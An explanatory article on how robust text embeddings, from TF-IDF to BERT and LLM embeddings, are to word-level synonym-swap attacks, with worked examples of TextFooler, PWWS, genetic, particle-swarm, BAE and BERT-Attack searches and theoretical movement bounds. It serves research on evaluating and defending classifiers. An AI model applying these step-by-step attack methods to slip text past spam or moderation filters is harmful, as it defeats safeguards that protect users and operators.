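# How robust different text embeddings are to word-level adversarial attacks

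## What text embeddings are and how robustness is measured

A text embedding is a rule that turns a word or a whole text into a list of numbers (a vector). Spam filters, sentiment classifiers and search engines need such a rule because their statistical methods work on numbers. Many embeddings place words or texts of similar meaning close together, which helps a program trained on one wording handle another.

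A word-level adversarial attack tries to change a program's answer by replacing a few words in a text with near-synonyms that keep its meaning the same for a human reader. An embedding is robust to the extent that programs built on it give the same answers after these replacements.

The robustness of embeddings matters most to people who run classifiers that someone has a reason to fool. A spammer or phisher can reword a message until the filter lets it through, and one of the two test targets in *Evasion Attacks* (2026) is a spam classifier built on DistilBERT, a compact version of the BERT model described below. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, raise similar concerns about offensive-language filters and moderation systems around language models. Search engines have the problem too, often without any attacker. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness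 of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, test search systems on queries with typos, synonyms or new phrasing, and separately on passages that an attacker plants in the collection.

### What each family makes of one review

Take an invented review, "a dull film of a great play". It has seven words and it is negative about the film.

The oldest method is the **bag-of-words**. The vector has one slot for every word in the vocabulary, and the review puts a 2 in the slot for "a", a 1 in the slots for "dull", "film", "of", "great" and "play", and a 0 everywhere else. Word order disappears, so "a great film of a dull play" gets exactly the same vector. **TF-IDF** keeps the slots but weights each count by how rare the word is. In the definition that Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau (2023), in *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers*, use, the number for word j is

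(m_j / T) × log(|C| / n_j)

where m_j is how often the word occurs in the text, T is the length of the text, |C| is the number of texts in a reference collection and n_j is the number of those texts that contain the word. Suppose the collection holds 1,000 reviews, of which 990 contain "a" and 50 contain "dull". Then "dull" gets 1/7 × ln 20, about 0.43, and "a" gets about 0.003. Neither scheme has any notion of meaning. Le and Mikolov (2014), in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents*, point out that word counts leave "powerful", "strong" and "Paris" equally far apart, and in the same way "dreary" is no closer to "dull" than "Paris" is.

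**Static word vectors** are stored in a lookup table with one vector per word, commonly of 300 numbers. A word that is not in the table has no vector. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, which learns the vectors from a prediction task on raw text. One version predicts a word from the four words before it and the four after it, and the other predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "dull" is close to "dreary". It may also be close to "great", because reviewers use both words in the same positions, which is a problem when the vectors are used to look up synonyms. *Text-ADBench* (2025) describes GloVe as adding statistics from the whole corpus to word2vec's local windows.

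fastText fills that gap. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, build a word's vector as the sum of vectors for its fragments of three to six characters. With a hyphen for the edge of the word, the three-character fragments of "dull" are -du, dul, ull and ll-. The typo "dulll" contains all four of them, so fastText gives it a vector with a good deal in common with the right one. "Dreary" shares none of them, and its closeness to "dull" has to come from the training text.

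A simple way to combine the seven word vectors into one vector for the review is to average them, but this loses the word order again. **doc2vec**, the method Le and Mikolov proposed, gives the text a vector of its own. Training learns word vectors and text vectors together, by using them to predict the words of each text. For a new review, the program holds the word vectors fixed and adjusts a new text vector until it predicts the review's words as well as possible. Changing one word of the review therefore changes the optimisation problem that determines its vector. On film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, a simple classifier using doc2vec vectors had an error rate of 12.2%, compared with 19.9% for averaged word vectors.

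In the embeddings described so far, "play" has a single vector, whether it means a drama or a move in baseball. **Contextual embeddings** give a word a vector that depends on the sentence it appears in. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which runs one language model from left to right and another from right to left and combines their internal states at each word. GloVe's nearest neighbours of "play" were words like "playing", "game" and "football". ELMo's vector for "play" in a sentence about Broadway was closest to its vector for "play" in a sentence about actors. ELMo also builds its vectors from characters, so every string gets one.

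BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a transformer, a network in which each token's vector can depend directly on all the other tokens. Replacing "dull" with "dreary" therefore also changes the vectors of "film" and "play". A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000, so a rare word is split into several tokens. During training, 15% of the tokens are hidden, and the model learns to predict them from the context on both sides.

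BERT's vectors are poor descriptions of a whole text. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) tested how well the closeness of two sentence vectors agreed with human ratings of the sentences' similarity. It measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Out of a maximum of 100, averaged GloVe vectors scored 61.32 and averaged BERT vectors 54.81. The paper's **sentence encoder**, SBERT, scored 74.89. SBERT adds an averaging step to BERT and is trained further on pairs of sentences, labelled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

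The newest family of embeddings comes from **large language models**, which read from left to right and predict the next token. Only the state at the last token can reflect the whole text, so the simplest method uses that internal state as the vector. *ReverseEOL* (2026) notes that this state is biased towards predicting the next word rather than representing the text's meaning. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) lists the usual remedies as prompting the model to compress the text into one word, training it further, or reading an earlier layer than the last. In *Qwen3 Embedding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use extra training. They append an end marker to the text and take the vector from the last layer at that marker. They train first on about 150 million synthetic text pairs, so that related texts get similar vectors, and then on about 12 million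 selected pairs. The vectors have 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, depending on model size. A user can also put an instruction before a query, so the same sentence can have different vectors for different tasks.

Distances in one of these families are not directly comparable to distances in another. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) compared all pairs among about 80,000 English words and found that several embeddings from language models, including LLaMA's and OpenAI's ADA, gave random pairs a higher cosine similarity than word2vec, GloVe or SBERT did. A similarity of 0.9 after a word swap may therefore mean a tiny change in one embedding but be ordinary for unrelated words in another.

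### The pipeline around the embedding

Embeddings are only one part of a text classifier. As Formento and colleagues describe it, a tokenizer splits the text, a base model produces a vector for each token, a pooling step merges the vectors, and a classifier head outputs the label. Many older systems start with static vectors and pass them to a separate network, called an encoder. An attack succeeds when it changes the label, so any robustness figure measures the whole classifier, even when a paper's headline attributes it to "GloVe" or "BERT".

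Peters and colleagues joined ELMo's vectors to static vectors for the same words, so a system described as using ELMo may well also use GloVe. The encoder also affects robustness. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports attacks on two networks that work on word vectors, one convolutional (WordCNN) and one recurrent (WordLSTM). Under the A2T attack, the convolutional network kept 44.28% accuracy and the recurrent one 38.56%. Under the GAversary attack, the recurrent network did better, keeping 7.04% against 5.82% for the convolutional one.

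Embeddings also differ in whether they change during training on a task. A **frozen** embedding stays fixed while the later parts of the model learn the task, whereas a **fine-tuned** one is trained along with them. Peters and colleagues froze ELMo's weights while training the classifier. Devlin and colleagues added a single output layer to BERT and fine-tuned the whole model. That layer takes the vector of a special token placed before the text, and they warn that this vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

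It is unclear whether freezing or fine-tuning word vectors is safer. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes word2vec on film reviews in which "dull" is common and "dreary" never occurs. Training moves the vector for "dull" towards the negative reviews and leaves "dreary" where it was. The two vectors, which started close together, are now further apart, and this helps an attacker who swaps one word for the other. Freezing the vectors avoids this but may reduce accuracy on ordinary texts. In a transformer, words share most of the weights, so the effect of fine-tuning on a word outside the training data is harder to predict.

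### Kinds of altered text

A word-level attack swaps whole words, searching the permitted swaps for ones that make the pipeline err. A character-level attack searches in the same way but changes letters inside words. A trigger attack inserts something, often the same odd word or phrase in every text, and need not preserve the meaning. Random noise involves no search. Catellier and colleagues, for example, replaced randomly chosen words in IMDB film reviews with random dictionary words to measure how far the TF-IDF vector moved. This is a sensible test of their mathematics, but a pipeline that passes it could still fail on a swap that an attacker would pick.

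The embedding families respond quite differently to a synonym and to a typo:

| Family | "dull" becomes "dreary" | "dull" becomes "dulll" |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words, TF-IDF | One slot empties, an unrelated slot fills | The word usually drops out |
| word2vec, GloVe | A nearby vector takes its place | No vector |
| fastText | A nearby vector takes its place | A vector from shared fragments |
| doc2vec | The fitted text vector changes | The word usually drops out |
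| ELMo | Neighbouring words' vectors change too | A vector from the characters |
| BERT, sentence encoders, language models | The vectors of other tokens change too | The word splits into other pieces |

A result on typos is weak evidence about synonyms. Li and colleagues found that search systems built on large language models handled misspellings better than BERT-type systems did, but synonyms remained a problem across model families. Large language models are still vulnerable to typos, though. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) found that character-level changes easily misled them on simple classification tasks, even though their training data from the internet must have contained plenty of misspelled words.

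### Four measures, on 100 invented texts

Suppose two pipelines, A and B, classify the same 100 reviews of 20 words each. Before any attack, A gets 90 right and B gets 70. The attacker then attacks the reviews that each pipeline got right, and turns 54 of A's and 35 of B's into errors. The successful attacks change an average of two words per review for A and three for B.

| Measure | How to compute it | A | B |
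|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Right before the attack / all texts | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy under attack | Still right after the attack / all texts | 36% | 35% |
| Attack success rate | Turned into errors / right before the attack | 54/90 = 60% | 35/70 = 50% |
| Perturbation rate | Words changed / words in the text | 2/20 = 10% | 3/20 = 15% |

A has slightly higher accuracy under attack and B has a lower attack success rate, so either could be called more robust. A buyer should probably still choose A, which is much better on ordinary reviews and no worse on attacked ones, though the perturbation rates show that B takes more rewording to fool. Clean accuracy has to be reported with the other figures. A program that calls every review negative has an attack success rate of zero and, if half the reviews are negative, an accuracy under attack of 50%, which is higher than A's or B's.

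Papers calculate the attack success rate differently. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* divides by the number of texts the model got right before the attack, as the table does. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by the total number of texts, which would lower A's rate from 60% to 54% and B's from 50% to 35%.

A low perturbation rate can be misleading, because an attack that succeeds only on the easiest texts needs few changes. *LBA* (2026) therefore excludes attacks from its comparison of text quality if their success rate is more than 20% below the others'. It also reports similarity of meaning, fluency and added grammatical errors, since a text with few changed words may still read badly or mean something different.

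These numbers depend on the attack as well as the pipeline. The WordCNN above had a clean accuracy of 76.83%, which fell to 44.28% under A2T, 27.58% under an attack called BAE and 5.82% under GAversary. Those are success rates of roughly 42%, 64% and 92%. GAversary changed 21.37% of the words, against about 13% for the other two, and queried the model more often. The numbers also depend on the texts. In *PivotAttack* (2026), with a limit of 100 queries per text, the same attack on the same type of model succeeded on 12.9% of Yelp reviews and 51.5% of the texts in MR, a set of short film reviews. Part of the gap probably comes from length, since 100 queries can test a much larger share of the words in a single sentence than in a long restaurant review.

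## How a word-level attack is carried out

If an attacker has 50 possible replacements for each word of a 20-word review, and can also leave any word unchanged, there are 51^20 possible texts, or about 10^34, which is too many to test. An attack is a method for finding one that fools the model in a few hundred or a few thousand tries.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which is a good example because several later attacks keep its structure and change one part. The attacker cannot see inside the model and can only submit a text and see the predicted label and the model's confidence in it.

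### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler first finds the words that the classifier relies on. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the confidence in the correct label falls. Write F_Y(X) for the confidence in label Y on text X, and X∖w for the text without the word w. If the label stays the same after the deletion, the importance of w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the label to Z, the rise in confidence in Z counts as well:

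I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

The attack sorts the words by importance, drops stop words such as "the" and "when", and works down the list.

Next it needs synonyms, and ordinary static word vectors are a poor source. The nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive" include "pricey" and "costly", but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, repaired this by adjusting ready-made vectors with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. Their method moves the vectors to minimise the sum of three penalties, where d is the distance between two words (one minus their cosine similarity):

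- max(0, 1 − d) for each pair of antonyms, which falls to zero once the two vectors are at right angles
- d for each pair of synonyms, so any distance between them costs something
- max(0, d_new − d_old) for each pair of words that were close in the original vectors, which discourages the method from pulling old neighbours apart

Counter-fitting used lists of 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs. Afterwards, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the rank correlation between GloVe's similarities and the human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58. With a stronger set of starting vectors, it rose from 0.69 to 0.74, while the average human rater reaches 0.78. The counter-fitted vectors are much better than plain GloVe, but their neighbours are not always synonyms.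 "Afford" is not a synonym of "expensive", and the neighbours of "British" still include "London" and "BBC".

TextFooler takes as candidates up to 50 of the closest words in these vectors, provided that their cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7. A part-of-speech tagger then filters out candidates of a different word class, which would remove "afford". The attack puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to compare the new sentence with the original. It discards candidates whose sentence falls below a preset cosine similarity.

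The last step is greedy. If any surviving candidate changes the label, TextFooler picks the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the model's confidence in the original label and moves to the next word in the list. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list with the label unchanged.

In the paper's prose, the similarity check compares each trial with the original text, but in its pseudocode, the check compares each trial with the current text, which may already contain several swaps. Under the pseudocode's version, many small changes can add up to a large one without any of them failing the check.

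### A six-word example

Take the invented review "a clever film with wonderful acting", and a classifier that adds up one weight per word, subtracts 1.5, and converts the total s into a confidence in "positive" with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The total here is 1.7, so the classifier is 85% confident that the review is positive. Deleting each word in turn gives these scores:

| Word | Weight | Confidence in "positive" without it | Importance |
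|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | +2.0 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| clever | +1.0 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| acting | +0.3 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| film | −0.1 | 0.86 | −0.01 |
| a, with | 0 | 0.85 | 0 (stop words) |

Deleting "wonderful" changes the label, so its score includes the extra term. With only two labels, this exactly doubles it, from 0.42 to 0.84.

The attack starts with "wonderful". Suppose its nearest neighbours among the word vectors are "amazing", "marvellous", "wondrous", "wonderfully" and "miraculous". The part-of-speech filter removes "wonderfully", which is an adverb, and the sentence-encoder check removes "miraculous". The classifier has weights of +1.8 for "amazing", +1.7 for "marvellous" and only +0.5 for "wondrous", which was rare in its training reviews. The three swaps give confidences of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.55. None changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "wondrous", which gives the lowest confidence,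 and moves on to "clever".

| Replacement for "clever" | Weight | Confidence in "positive" | Similarity to the original sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| smart | +0.7 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| ingenious | +0.6 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| cunning | −0.4 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

All three now produce the label "negative". TextFooler chooses "smart" because its sentence is the most similar to the original, even though "cunning" would give "negative" a higher score. The final text is "a smart film with wondrous acting". The attack changed two of the six words and used 13 queries: one for the original text, six for the deletions and six for the candidates.

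Attacking real texts takes more queries. Against BERT, TextFooler used an average of 166 queries per film-review sentence of about 20 words and 1,134 per full review of about 215 words.

The deletion scores are easy to interpret here because the classifier is linear, so they follow the weights. In a transformer, deleting a word also changes the vectors of the other words, so the score may reflect the effect of the missing word, which may differ from the effect of replacing it with a synonym.

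### What other attacks change

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, describe attacks on text by four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a way of transforming the text and a search method. Their software library lets people recombine these parts, and its versions of the old attacks are still in use. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) used its version of BAE, an attack from 2020, on questions from language-model benchmarks. Most word-level attacks share the same goal, any wrong label, so they differ mainly in the other three parts:

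| Attack | Source of candidates | Search | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | Greedy, words ranked by deletion | Cosine above 0.7, same part of speech, sentence similarity |
| Genetic attack | Counter-fitted vectors | Genetic algorithm | Distance limit, fit with context, cap on changed words |
| PWWS | WordNet, plus names | Greedy, ranked by saliency and effect | Few beyond the synonym list |
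| Particle swarm | HowNet | Particle swarm | Content words only, same part of speech, cap on changed words |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, word left visible | Greedy, ranked by masking | Cap on changed words, antonym filter for sentiment, sentence similarity |
| BAE | BERT, word hidden | Greedy, ranked by deletion | Same part of speech, sentence similarity |

The genetic attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) is older than TextFooler and searches more widely. It starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one word swapped. To make a swap, the attack picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours. It takes the eight nearest words within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted GloVe vectors, keeps the four that a language model finds most plausible in the context, and inserts the one that most raises the model's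 confidence in the wrong label. If no copy fools the model, the attack creates a new generation. It samples pairs of copies, favouring those closer to success, builds a child from each pair by taking each word at random from one parent or the other, and makes another swap in the child. It stops after 20 generations.

A genetic search helps because a greedy search cannot undo an early choice that turns out badly. On a recurrent network trained on IMDB film reviews, the genetic attack succeeded on 97% of texts and changed 14.7% of the words. A greedy attack using the same swap routine succeeded on 52% and changed 19%.

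PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, goes back to a greedy search and puts more thought into the order of the words. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, take candidates from WordNet, a lexical database that people compiled by hand. They also allow a name to change into another name of the same type, such as one place for another. For each word, the attack finds the synonym that lowers the confidence in the correct label most, and calls that drop ΔP. It also measures the word's saliency S, the drop when an "unknown" token takes the word's place. The order then follows

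H(w) = softmax(S)_w × ΔP_w

where softmax turns the saliencies of all the words into positive weights that add up to one. On the six-word review, with the same candidates as before, these weights run only from 0.15 to 0.23, so ΔP does most of the work. "Wonderful" scores 0.067 and "clever" 0.048. PWWS therefore swaps the same two words in the same order, but it has no similarity check, so it replaces "clever" with "cunning" and leaves the classifier only 23% confident in "positive".

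The order in which an attack replaces words matters on long texts. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, PWWS changed 3.81% of the words and cut accuracy to 5.50%. When the same WordNet swaps were ranked by saliency alone, the attack changed 14.38% of the words and cut accuracy only to 9.64%.

In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) changed both the candidate words and the search method. Their candidates come from HowNet, a database that labels word senses with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. Two words can replace each other if they share a part of speech and have a sense with the same labels. This gives an average of 11 to 14 candidates per word, compared with 3 to 4 from WordNet or from the genetic attack's filtered vectors. For "pie" in one film-review sentence, WordNet gave no candidates and the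 vectors gave six, including "tart" and "shoemaker". HowNet gave more than 60, including "pizza", "cake" and "ham". The labels are evidently coarse, and swaps like these may not keep the sentence's meaning.

"Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization" uses a search that treats each altered copy of the text as a particle in a swarm. The search records the best version each particle has reached and the best version any particle has reached. In each round, a particle may copy words from its own best version and then from the swarm's best. The chance of copying from its own best falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the run, while the chance of copying from the swarm's best rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the particles spread out early and converge late. After the copying steps, the search may also swap a word at random, which becomes less likely as more of the text changes.

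Because Zang and colleagues crossed each candidate source with each search method, their results separate the two effects. Against BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, greedy search succeeded on 56.2% of texts with candidates from vectors, 64.6% with WordNet and 74.8% with HowNet. Keeping HowNet and switching to the particle swarm raised this to 91.2%. Both parts of the attack matter, then, and by similar amounts. (The paper prints identical figures for two other combinations, vectors with the swarm and HowNet with the genetic search, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.)

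The wider searches need many queries. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) reports that the number of queries in an ordinary greedy search, which reconsiders every word after each swap, grows with W² × T, where W is the number of words and T the number of candidates per word. Ranking the words once, as TextFooler does, reduces this to W × T. For 20 words with 50 candidates each, that means about 1,000 queries instead of about 20,000. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) reports that the particle swarm needed around 140,000 queries for each successful attack on IMDB. An attacker who pays per query, or whose target blocks suspicious traffic, could not run it.

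Vectors and databases give a word the same candidates in every sentence. BERT-Attack and BAE instead use BERT to predict candidates from the context, which is the task it was trained on. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the chosen word and collects BERT's 50 most likely fillers. These fit the grammar well but need not preserve the original meaning. For "the food was good", BERT may well predict "bad" in place of "good". BAE uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, with a similarity threshold of 0.8, to remove such candidates. BAE can also insert new words next to the old ones.

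BERT-Attack leaves the word being replaced visible to BERT when it generates substitutes. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the reason with the sentence "I like the cat", where "dog" fits just as well once "cat" is hidden. With the word in view, BERT's top predictions tend to stay closer to it, and one pass through BERT supplies candidates for every position. When BERT's tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the attack combines predictions for the pieces and keeps the most fluent combinations. For sentiment tasks, it also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. BERT-Attack used an average of 454 queries per IMDB review, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler and 6,493 for the genetic attack.

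### Successful replacements tend to be rarer

In the worked example, "wondrous" misled the classifier because the classifier had seldom seen it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, tested whether this is a general pattern, for both single words and sequences of words. They counted how often each sequence of n words, or n-gram, occurs in the classifier's training set. A text's n-gram frequency is the average of these counts over all its n-grams.

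They ran six attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS, the genetic attack and the particle swarm, on 1,000 test texts from IMDB and AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic. The targets were a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT. They then compared each altered text with its original:

| Length of sequence | Frequency fell | Unchanged | Frequency rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 91.27% | 0.75% | 7.98% |
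| 2 words | 93.51% | 2.58% | 3.92% |
| 3 words | 87.29% | 10.55% | 2.17% |
| 4 words | 72.56% | 26.24% | 1.21% |

The attack's tendency to produce text that is rarer in the training set is clearest in word pairs, because they reveal swaps that single-word counts miss. In one review, the attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning". Although "stunning" was more common in the training set, with 22 occurrences against 6, "be stunning" and "stunning by" never occurred there. When the frequency of a three- or four-word sequence doesn't change, the most common reason is that neither the old sequence nor the new one appears in the training set.

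These percentages don't show that rarity causes the errors, since almost any synonym swap introduces a rarer word. Most words in running text are common, and most of the synonyms a thesaurus lists for a common word are less common. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes et al., 2020) included random WordNet swaps in its comparison. On IMDB, the substitutes were on average about 12 times rarer than the original words under PWWS, and more than 60 times rarer under random swaps. Yet RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, kept 87.3% accuracy under random swaps, compared with 41.0% under PWWS. So a rare substitute does little unless the attack also finds the right word to replace.

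There is better evidence that word rarity contributes to the drop in accuracy. Lu and colleagues randomly swapped words in IMDB reviews, and a convolutional network did worse when the swaps made the wording rarer but about as well as on the originals when they made it more common. They also trained models on texts altered to contain rarer word pairs. Averaged over three models and three attacks on IMDB, accuracy under attack was 69.3% with this training, 68.2% with training on texts altered to maximise the model's error, and 10.7% without a defence. In 2020, Mozes and colleagues replaced rare words in attacked reviews with common near-synonyms before classifying them, which raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the PWWS texts from 41.0% to 75.4%.

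However, an attack can succeed without rare words. The 2022 study by Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin analysed 170 IMDB reviews that crowdworkers had altered to fool RoBERTa. The crowdworkers' substitutes were less than twice as rare as the words they replaced, while TextFooler's were about 12 times rarer and BAE's about 7 times. The crowdworkers used an average of 10.9 queries per review. A defence that only looks for unusual words would probably miss many of their altered reviews.

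Both research groups counted how often words appeared in the classifier's own training set. If an embedding was pretrained on billions of words, that text may contain "wondrous" thousands of times, even if the film reviews contain it twice. Their counts may therefore exaggerate how rare the word was in the embedding's training data.

### The embeddings inside the attack

Most of these attacks use embeddings to propose replacement words, check the altered sentences, or both. Comparing embeddings with such attacks may therefore favour one family over another.

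Different sources offer almost entirely different candidate replacements for the same word. Formento and colleagues measured the overlap between two sources as the share of all listed words that appear in both lists. The average overlap was 1.6% between counter-fitted vectors and WordNet, 3.6% between counter-fitted vectors and a masked language model, and 10.4% between counter-fitted vectors and plain GloVe. They then attacked one BERT classifier on film-review sentences, using the same greedy search each time. Its accuracy under attack was 32.6% with candidates from a masked language model, 21.2% with WordNet and 13.8% with counter-fitted vectors.

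BERT did best against candidates that came from BERT. Garg and Ramakrishnan saw the same thing, and on Amazon reviews it was enough to reverse a ranking:

| Classifier | Before the attack | Under TextFooler | Under BAE (replacements only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 88% | 31% | 21% |
| Convolutional network | 82% | 42% | 16% |
| BERT | 96% | 30% | 36% |

BERT appears to be the least robust of the three under TextFooler but the most robust under BAE. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that the words BERT proposes may not change the internal state of a classifier built from the same BERT very much, because the two shared all their parameters before fine-tuning. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

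The way the attack chooses candidate words may similarly favor static vectors. Alzantot and colleagues made the attack's counter-fitted vectors by adjusting GloVe, and the models they attacked also used GloVe, although they describe the two sets of vectors as independent. A candidate that is close to the original word in the adjusted vectors will often be close in the unadjusted ones too, so the classifier's input changes less than it might with a dictionary synonym.

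TextFooler and BAE discard any word swap that moves the sentence's Universal Sentence Encoder vector too far from the original. If the classifier under test uses that encoder, or one that behaves much like it, this filter removes many of the swaps most likely to cause an error, so the classifier will look more robust than it is.

Zang and colleagues excluded words outside the model's vocabulary from their candidate sets. This is reasonable for comparing attacks, but it means that word2vec, GloVe and bag-of-words classifiers are not attacked with unknown words, which a real attacker could use.

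PWWS avoids most of this because it takes synonyms from WordNet, which is not an embedding, and uses no sentence encoder. TextAttack's version only forbids changing stop words and changing the same word twice. As a result, some of its swaps are odd. In one example from Mozes and colleagues (2020), PWWS turned a "smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into an "impertinent odoriferous and playful" one, and RoBERTa's prediction changed to negative.

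## How far a changed word can move each embedding

A swapped word can change a classifier's label only by changing the text's embedding. Catellier and colleagues proved upper limits on how much the embedding can change for concatenated word vectors, TF-IDF and doc2vec. These limits hold for any replacement words, including absurd ones.

### Limits on the movement

The proofs measure the distance between two texts of equal length by counting the positions where their words differ. This count is the Hamming distance, so "a dreary film" is at distance 1 from "a dull film". The distance between two vectors is the ordinary straight-line distance. An embedding φ is Lipschitz if there is a constant C such that, for all texts x and y of the same length,

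‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ C × d(x, y)

where d is the Hamming distance. It is Hölder with exponent 1/2 if the limit is C × √d(x, y) instead.

Two different texts differ in at least one word, so if d is the number of differing words, √d is never larger than d. With the same constant C, 25 word swaps can therefore move a Lipschitz embedding by up to 25C and a Hölder one by up to 5C. The square root would give the looser bound only for values between 0 and 1, such as 0.01, whose square root is 0.1.

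For s swaps in a text of T words, the limits are:

| Embedding | Limit on the movement | Constants |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors end to end | B × √s | B: largest distance between two word vectors |
| Plain TF-IDF | 4 × m × v_max × s/T | m: count of the text's most repeated word; v_max: weight of the rarest word in the vocabulary |
| Normalised TF-IDF | 4 × √(m × v_max / v_min) × n^(1/4) × √(s/T) | v_min: smallest weight in the text; n: number of different words in it |
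| doc2vec | L × s/T | L: depends on the trained weights, the window, the vocabulary and the original text's vector |

When word vectors are joined end to end, each swap changes a different part of the resulting vector. These changes are at right angles, so they combine by Pythagoras's theorem, which gives the square root in the bound. The proof also works if B is replaced by the distance between the words actually swapped, so close synonyms move the embedding only a little. The bound does not depend on text length, except that these systems cut texts off at a maximum length and ignore any swap after that point.

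In both versions of TF-IDF, a longer text lowers the limit on how far one swapped word can move the vector. For the normalised version, which scales every vector to length 1, the limit falls with the square root of the text's length. If a text grows from 100 to 400 words, the limit falls to a quarter for plain TF-IDF but only to a half for normalised TF-IDF.

The proof for doc2vec is much harder, because replacing a word changes the optimisation problem that defines the text's vector. Catellier and colleagues gradually change the old problem into the new one and bound how fast the solution can move. The result holds only when the share of changed words is small enough, and it applies to the exact solution, which software only approximates. To test it, they trained doc2vec on 1,000 IMDB reviews and replaced five random words in texts of increasing length. The vectors of longer texts moved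 less, roughly as the theorem predicts.

None of these results covers the output of BERT. The result for concatenated word vectors describes the input layer of a transformer, but later layers can amplify the change. Also, if the tokenizer splits "dreary" into two pieces but keeps "dull" whole, swapping one word for the other changes the number of tokens, so the Hamming distance between the two texts is undefined.

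### One swap in a 100-word review

An invented 100-word review contains ten common words, such as "the", six times each and 40 other words, including "dull", once each. As in the earlier TF-IDF example, each common word appears in 990 of 1,000 collected reviews and each of the others appears in 50, so "dull" has a weight of ln 20, or 3.00.

Swapping one word lowers one count by one and raises another by one. The plain TF-IDF vector therefore moves by exactly

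√(v_old² + v_new²) / T

If "dreary" appears in 10 of the 1,000 reviews, its weight is ln 100, or 4.61, and the embedding moves by √(3.00² + 4.61²)/100, or 0.055.

The general limit is 4 × 6 × 6.91 / 100, or 1.66, which is about 30 times the true movement. Part of the gap arises because the limit must cover the rarest possible replacement, a word that appears in only one review and has a weight of 6.91. The rest comes from the factor 4m, which Catellier and colleagues get by allowing every affected count to change by as much as the count of the text's most repeated word. Each swap changes only two counts, by one each, so √2 can replace 4m, which lowers the limit for this review to 0.098.

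The limit for normalised TF-IDF does not apply to this review. It holds only if the number of swaps is at most the length of the vector of weighted counts divided by 4 × m × v_max. Here that is about 19/166, or 0.11, so even one swap is too many. The embedding actually moves 0.29, and two such vectors can be at most 1.41 apart. The theorem describes how the movement grows with the number of swaps and shrinks with document length, and Catellier and colleagues' experiments support both patterns, but it cannot guarantee a limit for a typical review.

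Averaged word vectors move by the distance between the old and new word vectors, divided by T. For word vectors of length 1, that distance is √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity). The table uses invented but plausible similarities:

| Replacement for "dull" | Reviews containing it | Movement of plain TF-IDF | Cosine with "dull" | Movement of averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boring (common synonym) | 200 | 0.034 | 0.85 | 0.0055 |
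| dreary (rarer synonym) | 10 | 0.055 | 0.80 | 0.0063 |
| thrilling (opposite) | 10 | 0.055 | 0.70 | 0.0077 |
| Paris (unrelated) | 10 | 0.055 | 0.10 | 0.0134 |

TF-IDF ignores meaning, so the equally rare "dreary", "thrilling" and "Paris" all move the vector equally far, and only the more common "boring" moves it less. Averaged vectors do give credit for closeness, as "dreary" moves them about half as far as "Paris". But they give nearly as much credit to "thrilling", which reverses the meaning of the review. (The two movement columns are on different scales, so the smaller numbers for averaged vectors don't make them safer.)

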